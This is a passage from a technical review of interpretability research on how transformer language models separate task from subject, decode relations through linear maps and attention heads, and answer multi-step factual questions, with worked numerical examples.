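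A model was asked in several languages for the opposite of "small". Suppressing the features for opposites at the last position, in the middle layers, and activating features for synonyms taken from an English prompt changed the operation, so the model gave a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language. Replacing features for size with features for heat at the word "small", in early layers, changed the operand, so the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Exchanging the language features at the last position, in the first few layers, made the model give the original answer in a different language.

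The edits to the operation and the language are the most informative about whether the model represents task and subject separately. Information about both passes through the last position, so patching the whole state there could have changed them together. The narrower edits show that researchers can change one and keep the other, so the two must lie in at least partly different directions.

The synonym features began to determine the answer only at about four times their strength in a real request for a synonym, and the swap needed about six times. This suggests that the selected features are only part of how the model represents the operation. The shared features for "large" also had stronger links to the English word than to its translations. Part of the effect of the opposite features came from changing where attention heads attend, which the method could not trace. The edits show that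 the parts can vary separately, but they do not fully explain how the model combines them.

### Tracing a relation to attention heads

Patching shows when the relation is present at the last position but not which attention heads brought it there. To find out, Popovič and Färber trained probes, the best of which received each head's output separately and told five relations apart with up to 91% accuracy. A linear probe multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up, so Popovič and Färber could divide its score for a relation into one part for each head. If three heads contribute 2.0, 0.5 and −0.3 to the score for "capital of", for example, most of the evidence comes from the first. Because each head's output is a sum over tokens, they could also trace the evidence back to particular words. For a sentence about a bridge, the probe's evidence that one thing crosses another often came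 from the word "crosses", but sometimes from "bridge".

In the next, harder test, the probe had to choose among 16 relations, given five examples of each. In four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 67% and 72%. Scores varied widely between relations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32 layers), the score was 99% for the constellation in which an object lies and 40% for "part of".

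More specific relations were generally easier for probes to read. Popovič and Färber measured specificity by counting how many different values a relation takes in Wikidata, a public database of facts. A relation whose value is a constellation, for example, has only 88 possible values, whereas "part of" can take almost any value. Probes were also less precise when the subject and attribute tend to be linked by several other relations, perhaps because the model represents several relations at once in overlapping directions. A third possible explanation is that vague relations are hard for the model itself to identify. The correlations cover only 16 relations and are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

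For the easier relations, the probe also relied on fewer heads, with a handful supplying most of its evidence. Popovič and Färber caution that the scores explain the probe's decision and not the model's own computation, so they do not show that the model stores specific relations in a few heads and spreads general ones over many. The probe may also have learned to recognise typical vocabulary, since relations with similarly worded examples were easier to classify. But this does not seem to be the main explanation, because only 5% to 8% of the probe's errors clearly followed such vocabulary.

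A relation that probes can easily identify may still be hard to transplant. Probes identified the constellation relation with almost no trouble, but it was among the exceptions when Wang and colleagues inserted relation states into prompts that contained only a subject. The comparison is loose because the models and prompts were different. But even when a state identifies the relation perfectly, the model can fail if later layers cannot retrieve the constellation from the information they have about the star.

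## How later layers carry out the task on the subject

By the middle layers of a model processing "The capital of France is", the state at "France" contains facts about France and the state at the last position encodes the relation. Later layers must then use both to produce "Paris". Researchers have described this step as a linear map applied to the subject representation, as a sum of partial contributions, and as the selection of a pathway. These descriptions overlap, but they make different predictions for some prompts.

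### One linear map per relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how complicated the step is. Let s be the subject representation at a middle layer, and o the final-layer state at the last position, which the model converts into its prediction. Many layers of attention and MLPs lie between them. For a given relation r, the researchers proposed that all this computation comes close to

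o ≈ W_r · s + b_r

The matrix W_r and the vector b_r are the same for every subject. This map is called a linear relational embedding.

They did not train W_r. They calculated it from the model's Jacobian, a table of how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly:

1. Take eight subjects with known answers, and run the model on each in turn, with the other seven as examples in the prompt.
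2. For each subject, compute the Jacobian J and the offset o − J · s.
3. Average the eight Jacobians to get W_r and the eight offsets to get b_r.

As an example with invented values, suppose each state is a single number. For one subject, s is 2, o is 5 and the slope is 3, so the offset is 5 − 3 · 2 = −1. For another, s is 4, o is 10 and the slope is 2, so the offset is 10 − 2 · 4 = 2. Averaging the slopes gives W = 2.5, and averaging the offsets gives b = 0.5. For a new subject with s = 3, the map predicts o = 2.5 · 3 + 0.5 = 8.

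The average Jacobian, W_r, underestimates how much o changes. On four relations that Hernandez and colleagues checked, the true change was about 2.5 to 4.3 times larger, so they multiplied W_r by a constant, which was 2.25 in GPT-J (28 layers).

Hernandez and colleagues called a map faithful for a subject if its top-ranked word was the same as the model's. Of 47 relations, 48% had a map that was faithful for most subjects. For capitals in GPT-J, the rate was 84% to 87%, depending on the wording of the prompt. For a company's chief executive, it never exceeded 6%, although GPT-J named 69 of the executives correctly. Most of the relations with the lowest rates had names of people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these sets of possible answers are large and may need processing over several layers.

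They also ran the map backwards. To make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they took the final state o′ from a prompt about the guitarist Cat Stevens and calculated how s would have to change to produce it:

change in s = W_r⁻¹ · (o′ − o)

Adding this change to the state at "Miles Davis" made the model answer "guitar". Such edits succeeded 81% of the time on average across relations, with the layer chosen separately for each relation. Average faithfulness was only 59%, so a direction computed from the map often changes the later layers' output even where the map predicts that output poorly.

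The subject representation can also contain an answer that the later layers do not use. When a prompt stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J nearly always repeated it. Across 11,891 such prompts, GPT-J ranked the true answer first 2% of the time, while the map, applied to the representation of the subject at its last mention, ranked it first 54% of the time.

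### Why the map fails for some relations

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found the same spread in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. The map's answer matched the model's for 87.5% of capitals and 7.5% of people's fathers. They suspected that the difference lies mainly in the subject representation. To test this, they computed Jacobians from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", which names no relation, and measured how highly the resulting readout ranked the answer to each relation's question.

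Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the map's faithfulness, and in six other models the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. A linear map therefore tends to work when the answer is already prominent in what the model has retrieved about the subject. The readout placed the correct capital among its top five words for 42% of countries, but the correct father for only 1% of people.

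Some high scores mean little, however, because Rohweder and colleagues, like Hernandez and colleagues, counted only the first token of an answer. When the task was to name the university a person attended, the model's answer began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a map can match that token without any information about the person.

Some of the failures may also come from estimating the map from only eight subjects. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes on much more data per relation. The probes could predict the answer's output embedding, the vector the model uses to score that word, where Hernandez and colleagues had reported no linear relationship. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, ranged from 0.44 for films to 0.69 for people. This is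 evidence that a linear probe can extract the attributes, though the model may not extract them the same way.

It is also doubtful that each matrix represents one relation. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik et al., 2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and found that the maps extract coarse properties. For instance, the map from a capital city to its country and the map from a dish to its country both extract something like "country of X". If so, W_r only partly identifies the relation.

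### Adding up partial evidence

A linear map describes the result of the later layers but doesn't identify the components that produce it. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied these components in Pythia-2.8b (32 layers), using prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They projected each component's output at the last position onto the vocabulary to see which words' scores it raised. They also split each attention head's effect by the token it came from.

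They found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads read mainly from the subject and raise its attributes. They often do this whatever the prompt asks for. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises "basketball".
- Relation heads read mainly from the relation and raise many possible answers, such as a range of countries. Replacing their outputs with those from prompts about other subjects did not reduce performance on average.
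- Mixed heads read from both.
- MLPs at the last position raise many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

Chughtai and colleagues argue that the right answer wins because it is the one that all four raise. The following logits are invented to show how this could work for the capital of France:

| Source (invented values) | Paris | Tokyo | euro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
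| Relation heads | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed heads | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MLPs | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Sum | 6.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The subject heads alone would predict "euro" and the relation heads alone would predict "Tokyo", but "Paris" has the highest sum. If these were the only three words, the softmax would give "Paris" a probability of about 88%. A lead of 2.5 produces this probability because the softmax exaggerates differences between logits, so also raising the logits of some wrong answers lowers the probability of the right answer only a little.

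Apart from normalisation, the logits of any transformer are a sum of its components' outputs, so a sum at the last step is expected. The result is informative because some components raise the right answer's logit while depending on only one half of the prompt. Geva and colleagues had described attention heads that extract the requested attribute, and a head that produces "basketball" in reply to a question about a country does not fit that description.

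This independence has limits. Some subject heads depend on the relation indirectly, because it affects how strongly they attend to the subject. In mixed heads, even the contribution from the relation's tokens often favours the correct answer, because the subject comes first in these prompts and information about it has already spread to the words that follow. Chughtai and colleagues also saw preliminary signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Their dataset was small and handwritten, and they accepted prompts if the correct answer was among the model's top ten predictions.

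### A relation term and a subject term

The linear map also adds a vector, b_r, that is the same for every subject. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) tested the matrix and b_r separately. For 14 relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, the matrix alone matched GPT-J's answer 90% of the time, compared with 95% for the full map. For other relations, dropping b_r lowered the match rate from 61% to 40%.

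In a test of Llama-7b (32 layers) on the typical colours of things in several languages, the matrix alone matched the model 19% of the time, the full map 70%, and adding b_r to the subject's state without any matrix 45%. Adding a constant that favours colour words helps a lot when there are few colours to choose from, but a constant is of little use for plurals, where every noun has a different answer.

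Rohweder and colleagues went further and exchanged the parts between relations. They took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and combined the constant for "capital" with the matrix for "largest city", and the reverse. They did the same for the sports that 24 athletes play and their positions. The table shows how often the combination gave the right answer for the relation that supplied the constant:

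| Relation supplying the constant | Own matrix | Matrix from the paired relation | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (22 countries) | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city (22 countries) | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Position in sport (24 athletes) | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport (24 athletes) | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The constant mostly determined which relation the map computed. The researchers had estimated it from other countries, so it could not simply contain the answer, and on its own it did not produce any country's capital. This is close to what one would expect from Chughtai and colleagues' account, which has one term for the relation and another for the subject.

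However, the paired relations are very similar. If Christ and colleagues are right, the matrices for "capital" and "largest city" may both extract a country's cities, so exchanging them would change little. The result might not hold for relations as different as a country's capital and its currency. The map also reproduced only 12 of the 22 capitals that the model gave correctly, so the model must use something that the map leaves out.

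### Instructions and the choice of pathway

*Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) argues that the task representation determines which later components take part in the computation, in addition to making a set of candidate answers more likely. The study used OLMo-2 models with 1 billion parameters (16 layers) and 7 billion parameters (32 layers). In its prompts, an instruction such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym." comes before the word to process.

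They call the state at the instruction's last token an instruction vector. Because of the causal mask, this state contains no information about the word that follows the instruction. To test whether the vector alone can convey the task, they replaced the whole instruction with a filler token and overwrote the filler's state with the saved vector at one or two layers. They then measured the change in the reciprocal rank of the correct answer.

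Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that the vectors are superadditive, meaning that patching two layers together has a larger effect than the sum of patching each alone:

effect(i and j) ≥ effect(i) + effect(j)

Their averages support this for only some tasks. When the 1-billion-parameter base model had to decide whether an animal can fly, patching layers 4 and 8 together raised the reciprocal rank by 0.17. Neither layer alone was among the ten best settings, so neither can have raised it by more than 0.05. When the same model had to name an animal's colour, patching layers 6 and 7 together raised it by 0.14, less than the sum of their separate gains of 0.11 and 0.10. For antonyms in an instruction-tuned version, patching layer 3 alone worked as well as patching the best pair.

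The measure itself can also create superadditivity. Suppose that the correct answer is ranked 100th and each patch divides its rank by ten. One patch raises the reciprocal rank from 0.01 to 0.1, a gain of 0.09. Two patches raise it to 1, a gain of 0.99, although the second patch also only divides the rank by ten. The two patches also affect the same token, so the patch at the higher layer overwrites whatever the lower one has become by that layer. A pair may work better partly because a suitable state is then available to later tokens over a wider range of layers.

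The evidence that instruction vectors select pathways comes from a different method, which Bigoulaeva and colleagues applied only to the smaller models. They treated each MLP and normalisation step as linear near its current input, which let them split the computation into paths from an input token to the output. They followed each head only to the token it attended to most, and kept the paths that placed the correct answer in the top 100. The paths from the end of the instruction used nearly the same heads in layers 0 to 3 for comparatives, antonyms and animals' colours, but different heads for each task in later layers.

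The researchers conclude that early components shared across tasks build the vector, which then selects a task-specific pathway. But the tracing involved no intervention, and different tasks could use different late heads for other reasons. A stronger test would insert the antonym vector into a prompt about comparatives and check whether the active heads change. Variengien and Winsor came close to this test when they compared patched and ordinary runs in Pythia-2.8b and found that a transplanted request activated much of the normal mechanism.

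Bigoulaeva and colleagues also conclude that base models, which have only learned to predict text, already form instruction vectors but need instruction tuning to use them as selectors. The table gives the largest improvement from patching in the 1-billion-parameter model, before and after fine-tuning on examples of instructions with good responses:

| Task | Reciprocal rank, base | Reciprocal rank, tuned | Answer's logit, base | Answer's logit, tuned |
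|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | +0.16 | +0.14 | −5.42 | +1.73 |
| Comparative | +0.08 | +0.08 | −5.94 | +1.46 |
| Animal's colour | +0.15 | +0.11 | +1.15 | +3.15 |
| Can the animal fly? | +0.17 | +0.05 | −0.40 | +4.18 |

The ranks improved at least as much in the base model, so its vectors carry the task. Patching raised the answer's logit on all four tasks only in the tuned model. This fits the claim that selection requires instruction tuning, but a logit can fall because every word's logit falls, and other tasks show the opposite pattern. When the model had to count objects in a sentence, patching raised the answer's logit by 8.72 in the base model and by 0.17 in the tuned one. The claim is therefore plausible for some tasks but unproven in general.

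### What happens to an injected task vector

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, followed a task vector through the layers above the one where they added it. They trained the vector directly instead of taking it from a prompt with examples. They adjusted its numbers until adding it at the last position made the model give correct answers. At layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, trained vectors averaged 83.5% accuracy on seven tasks, while function vectors and vectors taken from hidden states averaged about 37%.

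Much of the injected vector's effect passed through attention heads. Yang and colleagues applied all the later heads' matrices to the vector, added up the results and injected the sum instead. This recovered much of the gain. The most important heads were concentrated in the layers just above the injection and in the final layers.

For a task in which the model labels film reviews as positive or negative, the researchers then fitted a single matrix M to everything that happens between the injection and the final layer:

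change in the final state ≈ M applied to the task vector

Any such matrix can be split into a rotation and a stretch. If the output direction for the task's labels is (0, 1), rotating the vector (3, 0) by 90 degrees gives (0, 3), which raises the labels' scores. Stretching (0, 3) by a factor of two gives (0, 6), which raises them further.

Later layers mostly rotated the vectors injected in early layers. Projected onto the vocabulary, these vectors gave unrelated words, but after the fitted rotation they gave words related to the task. Vectors injected in late layers already pointed towards task-related words, and the remaining layers mainly changed the vectors' size. This helps explain Nadaf's observation that the logit lens can miss a task representation that works well.

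Trained vectors still had some effect in late layers, where vectors taken from prompts mostly fail. Training can find a vector that pushes the model's output directly towards the labels, so this result does not show that the model's own task representations work the same way in those layers.

The linear fit is also limited because the task vector is the same for every review, so M predicts the same change in the final state each time. That change can raise "positive" and "negative" above all other words, but the choice between them has to come from the review, much as the subject heads in Pythia supply what is specific to the subject. For capitals, where the answer is different for each country, a constant change could explain even less of the answer. The analysis of rotation and stretching covered only the film reviews.

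### Testing a condition, then choosing the answer

The tasks so far apply one operation to one subject. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) studied rules with a condition, such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". The prompt gives the rule, eight examples and a new number. The model has to test the condition and then output the word that matches the result.

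To separate the two steps, the researchers also used a swapped rule, in which larger numbers give "cat". They patched the last position of various donor prompts into a prompt with the ordinary rule and a number above 5, where the correct answer is "dog". In Gemma-3-4B (34 layers), the results in English were as follows:

| Donor prompt | Donor's answer | After patching layer 22 | After patching layer 23 |
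|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule, small number | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, large number | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, small number | dog | cat | dog |

At layer 22, the patched state encoded whether the condition was true, and the model applied the receiver's rule to that result. At layer 23, the state encoded the donor's answer. Patches at the number itself had the most effect at layers 14 and 15 and none by layer 20, which suggests that the model tests the number where it appears and then moves the result to the last position.

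Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated the experiment in six languages and two more models. The truth value was at layers 27 to 28 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B and peaked at layer 23 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. Of the 18 combinations of model and language, 17 met a criterion set in advance. The exception, Qwen in Tamil, narrowly missed it because of how the procedure picked the layer.

The routing step was harder to isolate. The researchers trained a set of directions, and swapping them between runs exchanged the answers "dog" and "cat" every time but exchanged "fox" and "owl" in at most 1.3% of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, the directions transferred to Tamil and Chinese versions of the rule as long as the answers were the English words "dog" and "cat". The directions therefore seem to represent those particular words rather than a general operation of choosing between two outcomes. A more complicated routing mechanism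 could still exist, since the search covered only small linear subspaces and groups of attention heads.

### What a sum cannot do

This task shows that the later layers cannot always work by pure addition. Suppose that the number and the rule each contribute separately to the lead of "dog" over "cat". Call the number's contribution n and the rule's contribution r. To answer all four prompts correctly, the model needs

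n(large) + r(ordinary) > 0

n(small) + r(swapped) > 0

n(small) + r(ordinary) < 0

n(large) + r(swapped) < 0

The first two lines add up to a positive total and the last two to a negative total. But both totals contain the same four terms, so no values can satisfy all the conditions. The models still solve such prompts, so the rule must change what the number contributes.

Simple factual recall may not need this. Paris can get the highest total score because the relation raises the scores of capitals and the subject raises the scores of things connected with France. Here the linear and additive accounts agree, provided that the matrix is about the same for every relation and the relations differ mainly in b_r.

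Selection can fit into the same equation. A head's output is linear in the subject representation as long as its attention weight stays fixed. Leaving out the MLPs and the changes that s undergoes between layers, one can write

W_r ≈ Σ over heads h of A_r(h) · W(h)

where W(h) is the head's own matrix and A_r(h) is how strongly the head attends to the subject when the prompt asks for relation r. If the weights hardly depend on r, every relation uses the same matrix and the process is additive. If they depend on r a great deal, the relation selects which heads read from the subject. For any one relation, the map can be linear in both cases.

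Facts with crossed answers could distinguish these possibilities. For example, one person might have been born in London and died in Paris, and another born in Paris and died in London. Asking for each person's places of birth and death gives four prompts with the same structure as the dog-and-cat rule. Pure addition cannot rank London and Paris correctly in all four, whatever general preference each relation adds. If a model reliably answers such sets correctly, the relation must affect what the model reads from the subject.

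The next step would be to save what the heads read from the person's name in the "born" prompt and insert it into the "died" prompt about the same person. Addition predicts no change, because those heads would contribute the same thing in both prompts, while selection predicts a shift towards the birthplace. Transferring only the heads' attention weights would then show how much of the selection happens through attention. Attention may account for only part of it, since Variengien and Winsor found that forcing the heads to attend as if for another question was not enough to make Pythia answer that question.

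## Questions that need more than one step

Completing "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is" takes two facts: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. If f gives the state that contains a city and g gives a state's capital, the answer is g(f(Dallas)). Texas is the bridge entity, which is both the answer to the first step and the subject of the second. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used this example to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

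Such questions are a hard test for the idea that early layers retrieve facts and later layers apply the task. The early layers can retrieve facts about Dallas because the word is in the prompt, but Texas has no token of its own. By the time the model has worked out "Texas", it has already passed through some of the layers that normally look up facts about a state, and it cannot return to them because each layer processes a token only once. One retrieval stage followed by one application stage would therefore produce "Texas" instead of "Austin".

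A correct answer does not prove that the model took both steps. Many texts mention Dallas and Austin together, so the representation of Dallas may already contain "Austin". To rule out such shortcuts, Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

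### Where Texas appears

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 two-step questions from Wikidata and tested six models. They dropped a question if the model could still answer it with the subject or the first relation missing. They would drop our example if the model completed "The capital of Dallas is" with "Austin".

They then looked for the bridge entity and the answer with Patchscopes, the method that Hochman and colleagues also used to put hidden states into words. When the model answered correctly, they found the bridge entity at the subject's last token in 46% to 75% of cases, and the answer at the last position in 71% to 86%. The table gives the average layer at which each first appeared:

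| Model | Bridge at the subject, question answered correctly | Bridge at the subject, question failed | Answer at the last position, question answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32 layers) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B (40 layers) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32 layers) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (80 layers) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32 layers) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
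| Pythia 12B (36 layers) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge appeared at the subject before the answer appeared at the last position. This suggests the model works out "Texas" at the "Dallas" token and later uses it to find "Austin". Biran and colleagues also found signs of information passing from the subject to the last position in 71% to 97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers.

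The layer numbers are approximate because Patchscopes can perform some of the computation itself. The researchers inserted each state at every layer while the model processed the prompt that draws out the description, and a state inserted at an early layer passes through many more layers before the model describes it. This extra computation may be why they found the correct answer at the last position in 33% to 65% of the questions the model had answered incorrectly.

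At the last position, MLPs promoted the final answer more often than attention did in all six models. Geva and colleagues found the opposite for single facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The difference could be because the MLPs at the last position look up facts about Texas once its representation reaches that position, but the studies also used different models.

### When Texas arrives too late

Biran and colleagues suspected that models often fail because they find the bridge entity too late, after the layers that could look up the next fact. They tested this with back-patching, which gives a state a second pass through part of the network:

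1. The model processes the question, and the researchers save the state at one position after a higher layer, such as layer 12.
2. The model processes the same question again, and the researchers put the saved state into the same position at a lower layer, such as layer 4.
3. The remaining layers run as usual, so the saved state passes through layers 5 to 12 again.

Among questions that a model answered incorrectly even though it could recall each of the two facts separately, back-patching the subject's last token could fix 32% to 66%, depending on the model, and back-patching the last position could fix 36% to 62%.

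A failure counted as fixed if any pair of layers led to the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs, so some of the successes may be due to chance. But chance alone would not explain why patches worked better at some layers than at others. In Llama 2 13B, patches at the subject worked best when the saved state came from the lower layers, where the bridge usually appears. Patches at the last position worked best when the state came from a high layer and went into a low one, which let the model process it the most.

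The timing of the bridge explains only some of the failures. It appeared later in failed questions in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two. A bridge at layer 9 is also not necessarily too late. Hochman and colleagues found that layers up to about 14 in Llama 3.1 8B could often supply a fact about a subject. Those layers may still be unable to use "Texas" if they have learned to process it only in a different form.

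*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility by training an 8-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts. The model saw 95% of the facts both alone and in two-step questions, and the other 5% only alone. It learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in two-step questions during training, but accuracy stayed near chance if that fact had appeared only alone.

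In both cases, the lower layers represented the bridge entity correctly by layer 5. For single facts, the answer was already present by then, and the upper layers only had to convert it into an output, so they never learned to look up the 5% of facts from a hidden state. Training only the upper layers to do this substantially improved the results.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the bottom four layers and the top four the same weights, so the network ran the same four layers twice. The second pass could then look up the same facts as the first. Accuracy rose to 97% on questions where only the second fact had been missing from two-step training, and to 84% where both had been missing. On natural-language facts from Wikidata, the figures were 79% and 66%.

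The looped model is better evidence than back-patching that the location of a lookup matters, because it works without anyone choosing the right layers for each question. But a small model trained on invented facts may have more specialised layers than a large language model, which is trained on the same fact in many contexts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) found a similar limit with invented biographies written in ordinary English. A model with 97% accuracy on single facts scored near zero on two-step questions. Adding training text that combined facts helped only for the people who appeared in that text.

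### Knowing both facts but missing the answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured how often language models have this problem. Their measure is the compositionality gap:

gap = (questions with both steps right but the combination wrong) / (questions with both steps right)

If a model knows both facts for 100 cities but names the right capital for only 60, the gap is 40%.

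They used 18 tasks, including facts, arithmetic and translation. Each prompt gave ten examples without naming the operations. In our example, the model would see pairs such as "Seattle" and "Olympia", followed by "Dallas". In Llama 3 3B (28 layers), the gap ranged from 20% to 100% across tasks. On four representative tasks, it fell from 72% in the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% in the one with 405 billion. Most of that improvement came at smaller sizes, and there was none between 70 and 405 billion.

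Some of these failures have little to do with combining facts, because the model also has to infer both operations from the examples. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added a short instruction, the gap shrank faster as models got larger, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model nearly closed it. Writing out intermediate steps also helped. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model from the same period.

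A model's wrong answers can show how far it got. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-step questions. The models recalled nearly all the single facts but answered only 11 or 12 of the two-step questions correctly. They typically erred by giving the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. This is equivalent to answering "Texas", and it suggests that the model completed the first step and then gave its result as the final answer.

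### Through Texas or straight to Austin

Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked at how models reach the right answer. They applied the logit lens at every layer and recorded how highly it ranked the input, the intermediate answer and the final answer. When Llama 3 3B translated a word's antonym into Spanish, the intermediate answer clearly appeared before the final one. For "bogus", the model would represent "authentic" and then "auténtico". When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the year appeared in the lens's output but the director did not.

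They call the first route compositional and the second direct. Most examples clearly followed one or the other, with the intermediate answer's highest reciprocal rank either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 in 82% of examples. The route was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22 across tasks), so models can answer correctly by either.

The lens can miss an intermediate answer, so "direct" here means only that it did not detect one. Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore patched states between tasks with the same first step but different second steps. Suppose the donor task is to name the largest city in the state that contains Miami, and the receiver task is to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. If the patched state carries "Florida", the model should shift towards "Tallahassee", which is not the answer to either task.

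They ran this test with antonyms translated into German and Spanish, on examples where the lens had found the antonym. Patching lowered the average score of the receiver's Spanish answer by 0.95. It raised the score of the donor word's antonym by 0.20 in Spanish and 0.24 in German. The increase in Spanish is the equivalent of "Tallahassee", so the later layers use the intermediate answer. But the increase in German shows that the patched state also contained part of the donor's second step or its finished answer, so the two steps were not cleanly separated at that layer.

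The choice of route was related to the geometry of the model's embeddings. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for a single vector t that leads from every input to its answer:

output vector of g(f(x)) ≈ input vector of x + t

Suppose, using invented values, that "Dallas" is at (1, 2) and "Austin" at (4, 3), and that "Miami" is at (2, 5) and "Tallahassee" at (5, 6). Adding (3, 1) to either city gives its state capital, so the model could go from city to capital without representing the state. The better such a vector fitted a task, the less often the intermediate answer appeared (r² = 0.65). Four other models gave similar results.

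One explanation is that training can turn a frequent combination of two steps into a single relation, which the model then handles like any other. That is plausible, but the correlation in Llama 3 3B is based on only 12 tasks and fell to 0.30 when a version of Patchscopes replaced the logit lens. The fit may also be due partly to the similarity of the answers. Birth years resemble one another, so one vector pointing towards years could fit many films without containing any information about their directors.

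### Subtasks at different depths

Two-step tasks can also combine operations that do not form a chain of facts. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 15 such tasks, each built from a pair of subtasks. One task was to find a word's antonym and capitalise it, so that "fast" becomes "Slow". Others were to name a country's capital in lower case, give the capital of the last country in a list, and name a landmark's country in French. The prompts had five examples and never showed the intermediate answer.

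The researchers first blocked attention to the examples from a chosen layer upwards. When the block started in the lowest layers, the model could not do the task. As they moved the starting layer up, the model gave first an intermediate answer such as "slow" and then the correct answer, "Slow". Yang and colleagues conclude that the model learns the two subtasks from the examples at different depths. The result shows that "find the antonym" can take effect without "capitalise it". However, "slow" is more common than "Slow", so a model that has only partly identified the task might give it by default.

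They then tested whether the state at the last position contained a separate task vector for each subtask. They averaged this state over 100 composite prompts and patched the average into prompts for one subtask, without examples. The strength of a subtask vector was the share of the improvement from real examples that the patch recovered. The following results are for Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers), with the best layer chosen for each subtask:

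| Composite task | First subtask | Second subtask |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym, then capitalise | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Country's capital, then lower case | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Antonym, then Spanish | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Landmark's country, then French | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Last country in a list, then its capital | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Last landmark in a list, then its country | 0.03 | 0.94 |

Yang and colleagues report an average strength of 0.66 for six representative tasks. Across all 15 tasks, the average was 0.60 in this model and 0.48 in Mistral-7B. Usually only one of the two subtasks transferred well, which the averages don't show.

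Even some of the high scores do not show a separate subtask vector. The prompts for "country to capital" contain only one country, which is also the last item in the list, so a vector for the whole composite task would also give the right capital. The antonym results are more convincing, because a vector for the whole task would produce "Slow" instead of "slow".

The logit lens showed a similar pattern in how the model carries out the subtasks. Across 500 prompts per task, the intermediate answer typically ranked highest in the middle layers, and the final answer overtook it a few layers later. When the task was to name a capital city in lower case, for instance, "Paris" would come before "paris". This fits the compositional route that Khandelwal and Pavlick found, though here the two answers are different spellings of the same word.

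To test whether the pattern extends to more realistic instructions, Yang and colleagues selected 69 prompts from TRACE, a benchmark of requests with several constraints. A prompt might ask for an introduction to Beijing in a particular data format and without opinions. For each of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they blocked attention to the constraints from that layer upwards. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, scored how well each response met the constraints.

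Scores for output format rose sharply when the block began between layers 17 and 20, while scores for required content and for tone rose more gradually, so different constraints seem to take effect at different depths. But a model doesn't need to work out a response's tone before its format, so this replication provides little evidence about whether the model uses the result of one step in the next.

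### Repeated, overlapping and bypassed stages

I think the two-stage picture still describes a single retrieval, but not a fixed division of the network. On the compositional route, the model repeats the lookup in later layers, with "Texas" as the subject. On the direct route, it treats the whole question as one relation and skips the bridge entity. The stages can also overlap, which is easier to see in longer chains.

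*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Patchscopes on questions with up to four steps. In Llama 3 8B (32 layers), two-step questions followed the expected order: the bridge entity first appeared at the subject at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer appeared at the last position at layer 10.1. For four-step questions, the answer appeared at layer 4.2, before even the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. This could not happen if each step had to follow the previous one.

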